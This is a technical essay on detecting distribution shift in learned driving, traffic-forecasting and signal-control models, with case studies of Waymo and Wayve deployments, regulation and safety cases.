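Even a perfect detector of foreign data would miss many of a model's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They paired 27 sets of foreign images with two kinds of neural network to create 54 scenarios. Some sets contained new kinds of object. Others contained familiar objects in images that were too bright, blurred or coarse, or deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

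The researchers knew which images were foreign, so they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those. With new kinds of object, this detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios, because the classifier also made mistakes on images similar to its training data. With altered images, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues conclude that very good out-of-distribution detection results can give a false impression of safety.

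One study proposes grading a monitor by how many wrong predictions it rejects and how many correct ones it lets through. The choice of grading affects which monitor looks best. Of the six real monitors the study compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most errors, but this advantage did not show when the study graded them on detecting foreign images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, adopted the proposed grading, partly because it avoids defining "out of distribution".

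A behaviour model needs a modified version of this test because it outputs a probability, which one driver's refusal to yield cannot prove wrong. Guérin and colleagues mention a more suitable definition, which counts a whole set of data as foreign if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. For merging, a tester could count a batch of encounters as an error if the predicted and observed yielding rates differ by more than ten percentage points. The guard's score would be the share of these batches that it flags. Each batch needs several hundred encounters, because with only 40 the observed rate varies by about six points by chance, even in the conditions the model was trained on.

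Guérin and colleagues also found that a monitor improves if its developers leave out the training examples that the model gets wrong. For one simple monitor, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. Developers should not do this for merging, because it would delete the 200 recorded refusals, and the guard would then treat every refusal as abnormal, even at home.

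#### Errors that come to light too late

One could reply to Guérin and colleagues that a vehicle cannot observe an error in time to prevent it. Dario and colleagues, a team that includes Guérin, concede that the set of inputs on which a model is correct is "purely theoretical", because identifying it would require knowing the right answer for every input.

This is a problem for running a guard, but much less of a problem for grading one. A tester working with recordings already has the outcomes, and can check whether an early alarm came before a bad prediction. The reply is stronger for situations that nobody has recorded, because there are no outcomes to grade against. An alarm about an unfamiliar vehicle or road is then a precaution, and a developer should report the frequency of such alarms separately from the errors the guard caught.

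### The Shifts dataset

The vehicle-motion part of *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few public tests that include a real change of country. It contains 600,000 scenes recorded by the test cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each scene has five seconds of past movement and five seconds to predict. The standard training set comes from Moscow in dry weather. The final test has home scenes from Moscow and shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan.

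The shifted scenes also include rain and snow, and the three cities have different roads, so the test cannot isolate the effect of local driving habits. One model that Malinin and colleagues tested still did substantially worse in the shifted scenes. Its displacement error, weighted by its confidence in each proposed path, rose from 1.03 metres in Moscow to 1.30 metres in those scenes.

That model, an ensemble of five networks, also gave an uncertainty score for each prediction. The score was almost useless for telling the shifted scenes from the Moscow ones, with an AUROC of 52%, but it was fairly good at identifying bad predictions. To measure this, Malinin and colleagues replaced the predictions with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain predictions, and averaged the error that remained at each step. The average was 0.26 metres, whereas replacing predictions in random order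 would give 0.54, half the overall error of 1.08.

These traffic results also support grading by errors. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have discarded a useful score. However, replacing a rejected prediction with the true path assumes a perfect fallback. A test of a real guard should use the actual fallback's prediction instead.

### A gradient-based score

In April 2026, De Vita and colleagues reported an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They add a small network to an existing prediction model and leave the model itself unchanged. The method has five steps:

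1. Split the five seconds of observed movement into two halves, and stretch each half to the length that the networks expect.
2. Feed the first half to the part of the existing model that condenses movement and surroundings into a list of numbers.
3. Train the added network, on home data, to forecast the second half from those numbers.
4. On the road, compute the loss *L*, which is higher the less probable the actual second half was under the forecast.
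5. Compute how steeply *L* changes with the values *h* that enter the added network's last layer. The score is the size of this gradient, ‖∇L‖.

The loss alone reached an AUROC of only 51%. A simplified forecast, with a single bell curve for one position, suggests why the gradient might do better. Suppose two forecasts both miss by 1 metre, one with a standard deviation of 2 metres and the other with 0.5 metres. Leaving out a constant, the loss is 0.82 for the first and 1.31 for the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the predicted position is 0.25 for the first and 4 for the second. The gradient thus increases far more than the loss when a mistaken forecast is confident.

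#### What 71% means on the road

If the scores for home and shifted scenes follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 71% is far too weak for a decision about a single scene. A threshold that flags 5% of home scenes catches about 19% of shifted scenes. If 2% of all scenes are shifted, about 7% of the alarms at that threshold are true. To catch 85% of shifted scenes, the guard would also have to flag about 60% of home scenes.

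Pooling scenes makes a shift much easier to detect. Under the same assumption, averaging the score over 26 independent scenes would catch 95% of shifted batches and falsely flag 1% of home batches. A car could collect 26 scenes within a few minutes, but scenes from one street are not independent, so it would probably need more.

But a satellite position and a rain sensor can already show that the car has left Moscow or that it is raining. The score should instead be tested on whether it is high where the model predicts badly. For Shifts, De Vita and colleagues report only how well the score separates the two groups of scenes, which is the kind of evaluation that Guérin and colleagues warn about.

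The score was less reliable on a second dataset, Argoverse. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and treated the removed scenes as shifted. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, but results varied more between training runs. The shifted scenes also often scored lower than the home scenes, so a guard that raises its alarm at high scores would tend to flag home scenes instead of shifted ones. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training went badly because they had removed so much data.

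### Why recordings miss the effects of switching

An open-loop test runs the models and the guard on recorded driving, where their output has no effect on the car. In a closed-loop test, the output controls a real or simulated car. An open-loop test is enough to measure false alarms and detection delay up to the first alarm. After that, the recording shows the drive that would have happened without the switch.

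Suppose a recording contains 20 attempted merges, and the guard raises its alarm at the eleventh. A tester who counts the refusals among the last nine as problems avoided is assuming that the car would still have reached those merges with the fallback in charge. It might instead have waited at the end of the first slip road, where drivers behind it would have braked or squeezed past, and never reached the later merges. The test also leaves out the handover and any effect of the fallback on how soon the guard switches back.

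De Vita and colleagues tested their score in a driving simulator, but did not use it to take control. They compared 1,000 safe drives with 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact. At intersections, the score's AUROC was 96%, against 68% for the best alternative. Whether one second is enough to avoid a collision depends on how soon the car starts braking. At 50 km/h, a car one second from a stationary obstacle is about 14 metres away, and needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the handover takes 0.2 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 km/h.

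Closed-loop simulation has a weakness when the concern is foreign drivers, because the simulated drivers also need a behaviour model. If developers fit that model to the home data, the simulated drivers yield as drivers do at home, and the test contains no shift. If they set the yielding rate to 50% instead, the test can show only that the guard detects the shift they had in mind. Recordings from the new city are a better basis for the model, as long as the simulated drivers can also react to the car.

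The next step is to run the guard in real cars with switching disabled and a safety driver supervising, to get realistic false alarm rates. To learn whether the guard improves driving, the operator can then enable switching on a random half of supervised trips and compare hard braking, abandoned merges, waiting times and safety driver interventions between the two halves.

### What standards and regulations ask

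ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate for the situation. One example is a behaviour model that overestimates how often drivers yield. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, an American standard, is built around a safety case for autonomous products. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

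A United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency, manufacturers must:

- run an audited safety management system over the whole life of the driving system
- show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with test tools that meet strict criteria for credibility
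- monitor and report how the vehicles perform after deployment
- record safety-relevant data on board

The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules.

WAM's summary does not mention local driving habits. The January draft's phrase "other road users and traffic context" could cover yielding rates but does not name them. A rule about complying with traffic law would not help in the merging example, because expecting a driver to make room breaks no law. The comparison with a competent human could help if that person knows the city. The duty to monitor performance matters most for a guard, because the counts the guard already keeps could be part of the evidence.

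The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. The 1958 agreement lets manufacturers sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further controls. Approval alone would therefore not trigger a new check of how people drive in the second country, although a driverless service may still need a national permit. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

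In June, WAM said the rules would take effect in about a month, but an official of the working party behind them told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027.

### The safety argument and its weakest step

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes where detectors fit into such an argument over a system's life. For the merging example, the steps could be as follows.

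1. Hazard. The learned model overestimates yielding, so the car pulls out in front of drivers who do not make room.
2. Requirement. Hodge and colleagues ask for numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a demand for "a robust detector". Here it could be at least 10,000 encounters between false alarms on average, and an average delay of at most 50 encounters when refusals rise from 20% to 50%.
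3. Data. The home recordings cover the intended conditions, contain nothing from outside them, have accurate labels and are balanced.
4. Verification. Independent testers show that the guard meets the requirement on data its developers did not use.
5. Response. The developer defines what the car does after each kind of alarm and shows that the fallback can take over.
6. Operation. The operator keeps checking the assumptions behind the first five steps, records every violation and revises the safety case.

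Detection in new cities is hard to verify even with a large dataset, because each city counts as one test, however many scenes it contains. To show with 95% confidence that a guard detects the shift in at least 90% of shifted cities, a developer would need to test it on 29 such cities without a miss, and the final test in Shifts has only two. The false alarm rate is easier to verify, because 300 hours of home driving without a false alarm are enough to support a claim of at most one in 100 hours.

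The weakest step in the argument is inferring the safety of the whole vehicle from the guard's performance. Hodge and colleagues observe that most research on detectors examines how data unlike the training data affect the learned component, not how the effects spread through the system. The usual patterns for safety cases do not capture this spread either. Some researchers even assume, mistakenly, that an input is safe if it is in distribution.

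For the merging example, the missing evidence would have to connect how often drivers refuse, how often the resulting abandoned merges lead to a collision, and how much the fallback changes that. A developer can measure the refusal rate within days. The collision rate is so low that measuring it takes a very large fleet, so developers measure hard braking or close approaches instead and have to argue that these predict collisions in the new city as they do at home. That assumption could also fail in a city where drivers routinely pass within half a metre of each other, because a close approach there may be a much weaker sign of danger.

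## Running the guard when a driverless service enters a new country

Because close approaches and collisions may be related differently abroad, a company needs local evidence before it removes the driver. Operators usually enter a new place in four stages:

1. A geographic limit in the software keeps the cars out of the new place.
2. People drive the cars there by hand while the sensors record.
3. The system drives, and a safety driver can take over.
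4. The operator removes the safety driver.

California requires the last two stages. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment. It must also present a safety case.

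At an average of 15 mph and four merges an hour, 50,000 miles would include about 13,000 merges, roughly ten times as many as the guard in the merging example needs to detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 25%. The DMV now also collects data on hard braking and immobilised vehicles, but its announcement mentions no measure of how other road users behave, so a company could complete the distance without checking its predictions of yielding.

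### The geographic limit as a guard

A geographic limit is the crudest guard. Its reference data are a map of approved streets, its score is 0 inside the approved area and 1 outside, and its fallback is to refuse the trip. It has no detection delay and almost no false alarms. To switch the model on for more streets, the operator gets permission to enlarge the area.

Waymo's service area in California has grown this way. The company began with San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, added parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and San José in 2025, and received approval for more of Northern and Southern California in August 2026 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

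The limit cannot detect a change inside the approved area, as Waymo's freeway service showed. Waymo opened the service in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 reported incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May, issued a recall in June and returned to the freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

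The repair did not solve the problem, and on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101. Another car that month tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other American markets.

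All of these cars were on roads that their maps allowed. A construction crew can close a lane overnight, and a police car can change how all the drivers behind it behave, but neither changes the boundaries on the map. The regulator's response was also a geographic limit, but a broad one that barred the cars from open freeways as well as construction zones. The DMV's new rules allow narrower restrictions on speed, weather, location or fleet size.

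### Waymo and Wayve in London

Two developers are preparing driverless services in London, and in November 2026 both still had a person at the wheel. Uber opened a public service there in September with 15 cars that use software from the British company Wayve. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver. Britain had opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but the service did not use it. Because the licence requires a safety driver, the driver's presence is little evidence of how well the software drives.

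Waymo had hoped to launch a full service in London by September 2026. According to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, the company still lacks a permit, Transport for London has not issued operating guidelines, and the launch is now likely in 2027. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* also says the company plans to open the service to the public in 2027.

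#### What the cars had to learn

Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that early in 2026 Waymo had 24 cars in London, which people had driven by hand for two months. A Waymo policy manager said the cars were learning about zebra crossings. British zebra crossings have flashing yellow beacons instead of traffic lights, and drivers and pedestrians often use eye contact to settle who goes first.

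Manual driving probably gave Waymo plenty of examples of waiting pedestrians. The distance driven isn't in the report, but if each car met ten waiting pedestrians a day, 24 cars would record about 14,400 encounters in 60 days. But those pedestrians were reacting to a human driver, and they may wait longer or step out sooner when the seat is empty and nobody can return their look. Waymo's Jaguars also have the steering wheel on the left, so even during manual driving, a Londoner who looks for the driver on the right will see a passenger or an empty seat.

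Behaviour can shift at each stage of entry, so a guard should keep separate counts for manual, supervised and driverless trips, and the operator should not assume that data from one stage describe the next.

Journalists name other difficulties in London, such as its medieval layout and jaywalking pedestrians (The Irish Times, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets*, 2026) and its many roundabouts (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026). These descriptions suggest what a guard should count, but they don't measure how wrong a model's predictions are in London.

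#### Claims and outside evidence

Waymo claims that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver over 220 million autonomous miles up to March 2026. This figure comes from the company's own analysis of driving in American cities, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive in London.

There is little independent evidence from London. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, which relays a report by the magazine Autocar, describes a Wayve car that stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of Whitehall. The system mistook the parked vehicle for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this incident without knowing how many parked cars the fleet passed correctly.

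Wayve's system learns from experience, without detailed local maps or fixed response rules. If such a system also gives no explicit predictions, a guard would need a substitute signal, such as how long the car has stood still while other traffic goes around it.

### The San Francisco power cut

An operator that watches each car separately can miss a risk to the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

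In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

This time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road for answers, which added to congestion that had already led police to direct traffic by hand. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

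City officials, citing Waymo's data, later counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Even if all of these stops happened at dark signals, the cars got through most dark signals without a long stop. The small share of failures still caused trouble because each stopped car also held up the traffic behind it.

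The same staff shortage delayed the people trying to clear the streets. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". At the city hearing in March, a supervisor pointed to video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

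Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account, because each car was following a cautious rule that made sense for one car. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who handle each car as a separate case may struggle to work out which has to move first.

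#### What changed afterwards

Waymo said it would send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its confirmation checks and emergency procedures. These statements do not show how the fleet would perform in another large outage.

California's April 2026 rules address several of the failures. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and remote staff must meet standards for training and qualifications. Local emergency officials can now close an area to automated vehicles electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

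Such an order depends on a working connection. The December outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Each car therefore needs to be able to get out of the way on its own, using a route or parking place it chose before losing contact.

### When every guard raises an alarm at once

People may behave differently in a new country, and this can affect every car in a fleet at once, just as a power cut can by changing the roads. A staffing plan that treats alarms as independent will therefore be badly wrong. If each of 500 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in a given hour, and their problems are unrelated, about five will need help, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in three million. But a shared cause can produce hundreds of requests within minutes.

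Suppose, for illustration, that ten remote assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 600 in total. On an ordinary day, each of the 500 cars sends a request every two hours, which makes 250 an hour. During an outage, each moving car sends two an hour. If none had to wait, the cars would send 1,000 requests an hour, more than the assistants can answer, so a queue builds up.

A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue stops growing when only 300 cars are still moving. Those cars send 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 200 cars are standing still, and each waits about 20 minutes. A software update that gives the cars better information can remove the long queue, just as hiring many more assistants would. If it halves the requests each moving car sends, demand falls to 500 an hour even with all 500 cars moving.

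When 100 cars in a fleet pool their evidence in one running sum, a single alarm switches off the learned model in all of them at once. If the fallback waits for large gaps in traffic, cars could block slip roads across the city, and if it asks a human for help, the requests all arrive together.

Sharing the evidence is still worthwhile, but the operator has to test the fallback with the whole fleet using it. An alarm about the population should not start with a request for confirmation from every car. The operator can stop accepting new trips, let cars finish their current manoeuvres and withdraw them in groups, as Waymo eventually did in San Francisco.

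### One model, regional models or a small adjustment

Once the guard shows that the home model does not fit the new country, the operator needs a better one. The operator can train one model on data from everywhere, keep a separate model for each region, or adjust part of the home model with a little local data.

#### A separate model for each region

*The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) argues for regional models, mainly to reduce retesting. Engineers who change a model have to show that the change creates no new hazards, and with a single model they must show this for every region. Under the proposal, a car that crosses a boundary fetches the next region's model, and a fault leads to a recall only in the region where it occurred.

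The main example has three regions. Snow falls from October to April in the first, never in the second, and from December to February in the third. If the first region's model causes crashes in snow in March, engineers retrain and retest only that model, and the other fleets keep running.

In this example, the third region has no snow in March, but its model may have the same fault and fail the following December. A regional recall is therefore safe only if engineers have checked that the other regions' models do not share the cause of the fault. Waymo's suspension of freeway driving outside California reflects this concern.

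Madala and Do's own data are very limited. They ran an object detector on 50 images from each of two datasets and found a sheltered pavement, where the detector missed pedestrians, in only one dataset. If such pavements appeared in 1% of the other dataset's images, a random sample of 50 would still contain none about 60% of the time. They also tested only perception and did not examine behaviour.

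Behaviour models mostly did better with shared training data than with separate local data in both the German–Japanese and the Stuttgart–Sunnyvale comparisons. A reasonable compromise is a common model with a small regional part that engineers can test and withdraw separately.

#### Adjusting twelve numbers

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a design of this kind on highway recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what drivers value from what they do. The method splits that value into a part that drivers everywhere are assumed to share and a part that is specific to the local driving culture:

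Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w

Here *s* is the traffic situation and *a* is an action. Ψ is a list of 12 numbers, computed by a neural network, that describes the expected consequences of the action, with later consequences counting less. *w* is a list of 12 weights that measure how much local drivers care about each consequence. *Q* is the overall value of the action.

The researchers first set every weight to 1 and trained the network on German recordings. Then they froze the network and fitted only the 12 weights to local data. The model takes the car's recent speed and acceleration and the time to collision in eight directions, and outputs an acceleration.

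Changing a few weights can change the car's behaviour. Suppose, for example, that Ψ has two entries, progress and free space. Merging now gives (3, 1) and waiting gives (1, 2). With weights of (1, 1), merging scores 4 and waiting scores 3, so the car merges. With local weights of (1, 3), merging scores 6 and waiting scores 7, so the car waits.

Lu and colleagues moved the German model to China with 1.33% of the Chinese data and to the United States with 2.2% of the American data. If those percentages refer to the datasets' reported distances, they amount to roughly 87 and 111 kilometres of driving. One test compared the distribution of time to collision in the model's driving with that in the human recordings. The errors below are in seconds.

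| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model with new weights | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Different network, 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Different network, 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

Refitting the weights removed most of the model's error. The saving in data is less certain, because the networks trained on local data had a different design. A fair test would also train the 12-weight model from scratch on local data. Results were mixed in the American test of driving styles, where new weights cut the speed error from 2.3 to 0.09 metres per second, but the acceleration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 metres per second squared.

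The datasets differ in speed as well as culture. Most German speeds were between 15 and 45 metres per second, while most in the Chinese and American tests were below 25. Much of what the weights learned could therefore be how people drive in congestion, which is an input shift. The study used only recorded highway traffic from three countries, with no zebra crossings and no road test.

A deeper limit is that Ψ stays fixed, even though the consequences it predicts depend on how other drivers respond. If fewer drivers make room than at home, pulling out has worse consequences than Ψ predicts. New weights can make the car more cautious about those consequences, but they cannot correct the forecast. For the merging example, the operator should refit the yielding probability directly, using the outcomes that the guard already records.

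### Restoring the model in a region

The rules for switching back to the learned model during a drive require encounters to resemble those in the home country again, so they don't help where people drive differently. To restore the model for the region, the operator has to repair it and also change what the guard classifies as normal. Several conditions should hold before the operator restores it.

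- Engineers have identified what changed, and have checked whether other regions share the fault.
- The repaired model predicts fresh local encounters well. With 400 independent encounters, the observed yielding rate has a 95% margin of about five percentage points. They should come from many trips and should exclude those that set off the alarm, because a guard tends to stop during an unusually bad run.
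- The guard uses the repaired model's predictions as its reference. Otherwise it would soon raise the same alarm again.
- The fallback and the remote staff can cope if every car needs them together.
- The model returns in steps, first making predictions without controlling the car, then with a safety driver, then in a few driverless cars. The operator writes down in advance what would make it withdraw the model again.

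A short period without incidents is weak evidence that a repair worked. Waymo's 13 construction-zone incidents came within about two months. To show with 95% confidence that a repair had cut the rate to a tenth, or 1.3 incidents in the same amount of driving, Waymo would need about 4.6 months without an incident. A company that wants to return sooner needs evidence from staged road closures, simulation and supervised drives through real construction zones.

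Switching the system off also needs testing. A paper by the California State Assembly describes a Pony.ai test vehicle whose driving system shut down after a series of errors. The vehicle then quickly hit barriers in the road. The DMV later returned the company's permit on condition that it use a safety driver. A conditional return like this suits a model that engineers have repaired but not yet tested at length.

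#### Who should decide

The car and the operator should both be able to switch the model off without asking anyone, since a delay could injure people. But the operator loses money while the model is off, so restoring it in a region should require approval from someone outside the company who has seen the evidence, including results from failed tests.

In California, the DMV oversees road safety. It will review Waymo's corrections before freeway driving resumes, and it wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The Public Utilities Commission separately reviews the plan for protecting passengers.

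Local bodies have little say in California. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion in 2026, pointing to the San Francisco outage and asking for local control. The California Public Utilities Commission ruled that such objections were outside the scope of its review. Waymo argued that local vetoes would produce a patchwork of rules. Britain's pilot scheme, by contrast, requires the consent of the local transport authority.

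The objection to a patchwork of local rules is reasonable for vehicle design, which should not vary from town to town. It is weaker for driving behaviour, because a city's traffic engineers and emergency services know things about its roads that a national regulator does not. They should be able to submit evidence and demand an answer before a model is switched back on, even if the regulator makes the final decision.

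## Guarding traffic forecasts and learned traffic signals

Learned models that forecast traffic or set signal timings cover a whole network minutes to an hour ahead, whereas a driving model covers a few road users for seconds. A wrong traffic model might therefore give a busy road too little green time, so that the queue grows until it blocks the next junction, but it seldom causes a single bad manoeuvre. Signal timings can also be dangerous if they assume that drivers stop for a yellow light and local drivers do not.

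### Forecasts that go out of date

Researchers usually test traffic forecasting models on data from a few weeks after the training period. In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained 13 models on data from one year, then tested them on the same dates in that year and the next. One dataset contains traffic flows from 170 sensors on Californian highways in the summers of 2016 and 2017. Another contains road speeds in New York, where the models were trained on data from spring 2019 and tested a second time on data from late May 2020, during the pandemic. The models predicted the next hour in five-minute steps.

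The table gives mean absolute errors. Flows are in vehicles per five minutes, and speeds are in the units of the city's data.

| Model | California, same year | California, next year | New York, May 2019 | New York, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN, which links nearby sensors | 15.76 | 69.17 | 4.68 | 7.46 |
| STID, which learns each sensor's identity | 14.27 | 36.76 | 4.65 | 6.19 |
| LSTM, which uses only the sequence over time | 16.47 | 16.84 | 5.19 | 4.50 |
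| MLP, a plain neural network | 16.07 | 16.23 | 5.26 | 4.47 |

The two simple models, LSTM and MLP, were slightly worse in the training year and much better a year later. In New York their errors even fell during the pandemic, perhaps because speeds on emptier roads are easier to predict. (The paper's text states that every model got worse in the later year, but its table shows these exceptions.)

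The MLP is STID without the list of numbers that STID learns for each sensor, which lets the model memorise the traffic patterns there. Removing these lists raised the error on the Californian data by 13% in the training year but cut it by more than half the next year. A forecaster with such lists also needs retraining before it can work in a new city, because it has no lists for the sensors there.

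For taxi demand in Chicago, however, the simple MLP was less accurate than STID, with an error of 22.22 in the following year against STID's 19.74. An operator therefore has to test the proposed fallback on local data here too.

In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024), the same team tested forecasters on data from four Californian sensor networks a year later, and on New York traffic speeds up to 2022. The LSTM again stayed stable, while models that link sensors got worse. The team attributes this to changes in how places relate, for instance when a new road or shopping centre opens.

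### Checking a forecast against the road

Guarding is much easier with traffic forecasts than with merging drivers, because the true flows are known within minutes. The first five-minute step of a forecast can be checked after five minutes and the last after an hour. The 170 Californian sensors produce 2,040 results an hour, compared with four merges an hour for the car in the earlier example. Neighbouring sensors often rise and fall together, so the results are not independent, but evidence still accumulates quickly.

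The operator can also run the fallback forecaster continuously and score both models on the same flows. The guard then adds up the difference between their errors, as CUSUM does with other evidence. Unlike a limit on raw error, this comparison allows for days that are hard for every model to predict. Switching is also easy, since both forecasts are already available and no vehicle is halfway through a manoeuvre.

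The break-even calculation for driving models applies here too. In California, using the MLP instead of STID adds 1.80 vehicles of error in the training year and removes 20.53 in the next. If more than about 8% of operating time resembles the second year, always using the MLP gives a lower average error than always using STID. For the New York speeds, the break-even share is about 26%.

An even simpler fallback is the historical average for the weekday and time of day. *Traffic Forecasting on Traffic Moving Snippets* (2021) describes a version adapted to the pandemic, which measures how the previous hour differed from its 2019 average and applies that difference to the next period. For example, if the last hour carried 200 fewer vehicles than its average, the forecast for the next hour could be 200 below its own average. *Residual Correction in Real-Time Traffic Forecasting* (2022) applies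 a similar idea to learned models, using their current errors to estimate their next ones. Such a correction may make it unnecessary to switch the model off.

### Learned signals and unfamiliar demand

Most signals use one of two simple schemes. A fixed-time plan gives each movement a set amount of green, usually according to the time of day. A vehicle-actuated controller uses detectors to extend a green while cars keep arriving, or to end it early. A learned controller chooses the next green based on earlier training. It learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it tries different choices and receives a reward for reducing delay.

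Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, compared learned and actuated control at a simulated four-way junction. They trained one controller on a single demand pattern, A, and another on three patterns. On pattern A, both controllers reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement.

They then tested both controllers on patterns that neither had seen. On pattern D, where the proportions of traffic turning and going straight were very different, the controller trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic turning left or going straight. The controller trained on three patterns still caused shorter delays than actuated control for most movements, although vehicles waited slightly longer at two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour.

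Kwesiga and colleagues optimised the actuated controller's timings for each pattern, which gave it an advantage in this test. A real fallback would use timings set before demand changed, so these results probably overstate the benefit of switching.

Unfamiliar demand is an input shift, which a guard can detect by counting vehicles on each movement. Kwesiga and colleagues measured the difference between demand patterns on a scale where 0 means identical. Pattern D was 0.603 from pattern A, and pattern E was 0.216 from A. The controller trained only on A did well on E, so a useful threshold may lie between these two distances, but three test patterns at one invented junction are too few to set it.

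### Signals with failed detectors

A learned controller depends on its detectors, which often fail. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which 25% reported no data. The researchers trained controllers in one traffic simulator and ran them in another, which stood in for the real world. The two simulators gave similar travel times until the researchers introduced a fault.

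The table gives average travel times, in seconds, at three single junctions modelled on real ones. The noise number is the standard deviation of the random errors added to the controller's observations.

| Junction | Condition | Learned | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | Noise of 20 | 63 | 114 |
| Bullhead City | No fault | 127 | 183 |
| Bullhead City | Noise of 3 | 369 | 183 |
| Bullhead City | Noise of 5 | 1,107 | 183 |
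| Tempe | 5% of detectors failed | 154 | 198 |
| Tempe | 70% of detectors failed | 370 | 198 |

The fixed-time plan uses no detector data, so detector faults cannot affect it. The learned controller should keep running in Tempe with 5% of detectors out and in Cologne even with heavy sensor noise, but not in Bullhead City with modest noise. A guard that switched at the same level of sensor error everywhere would be wrong for at least one junction.

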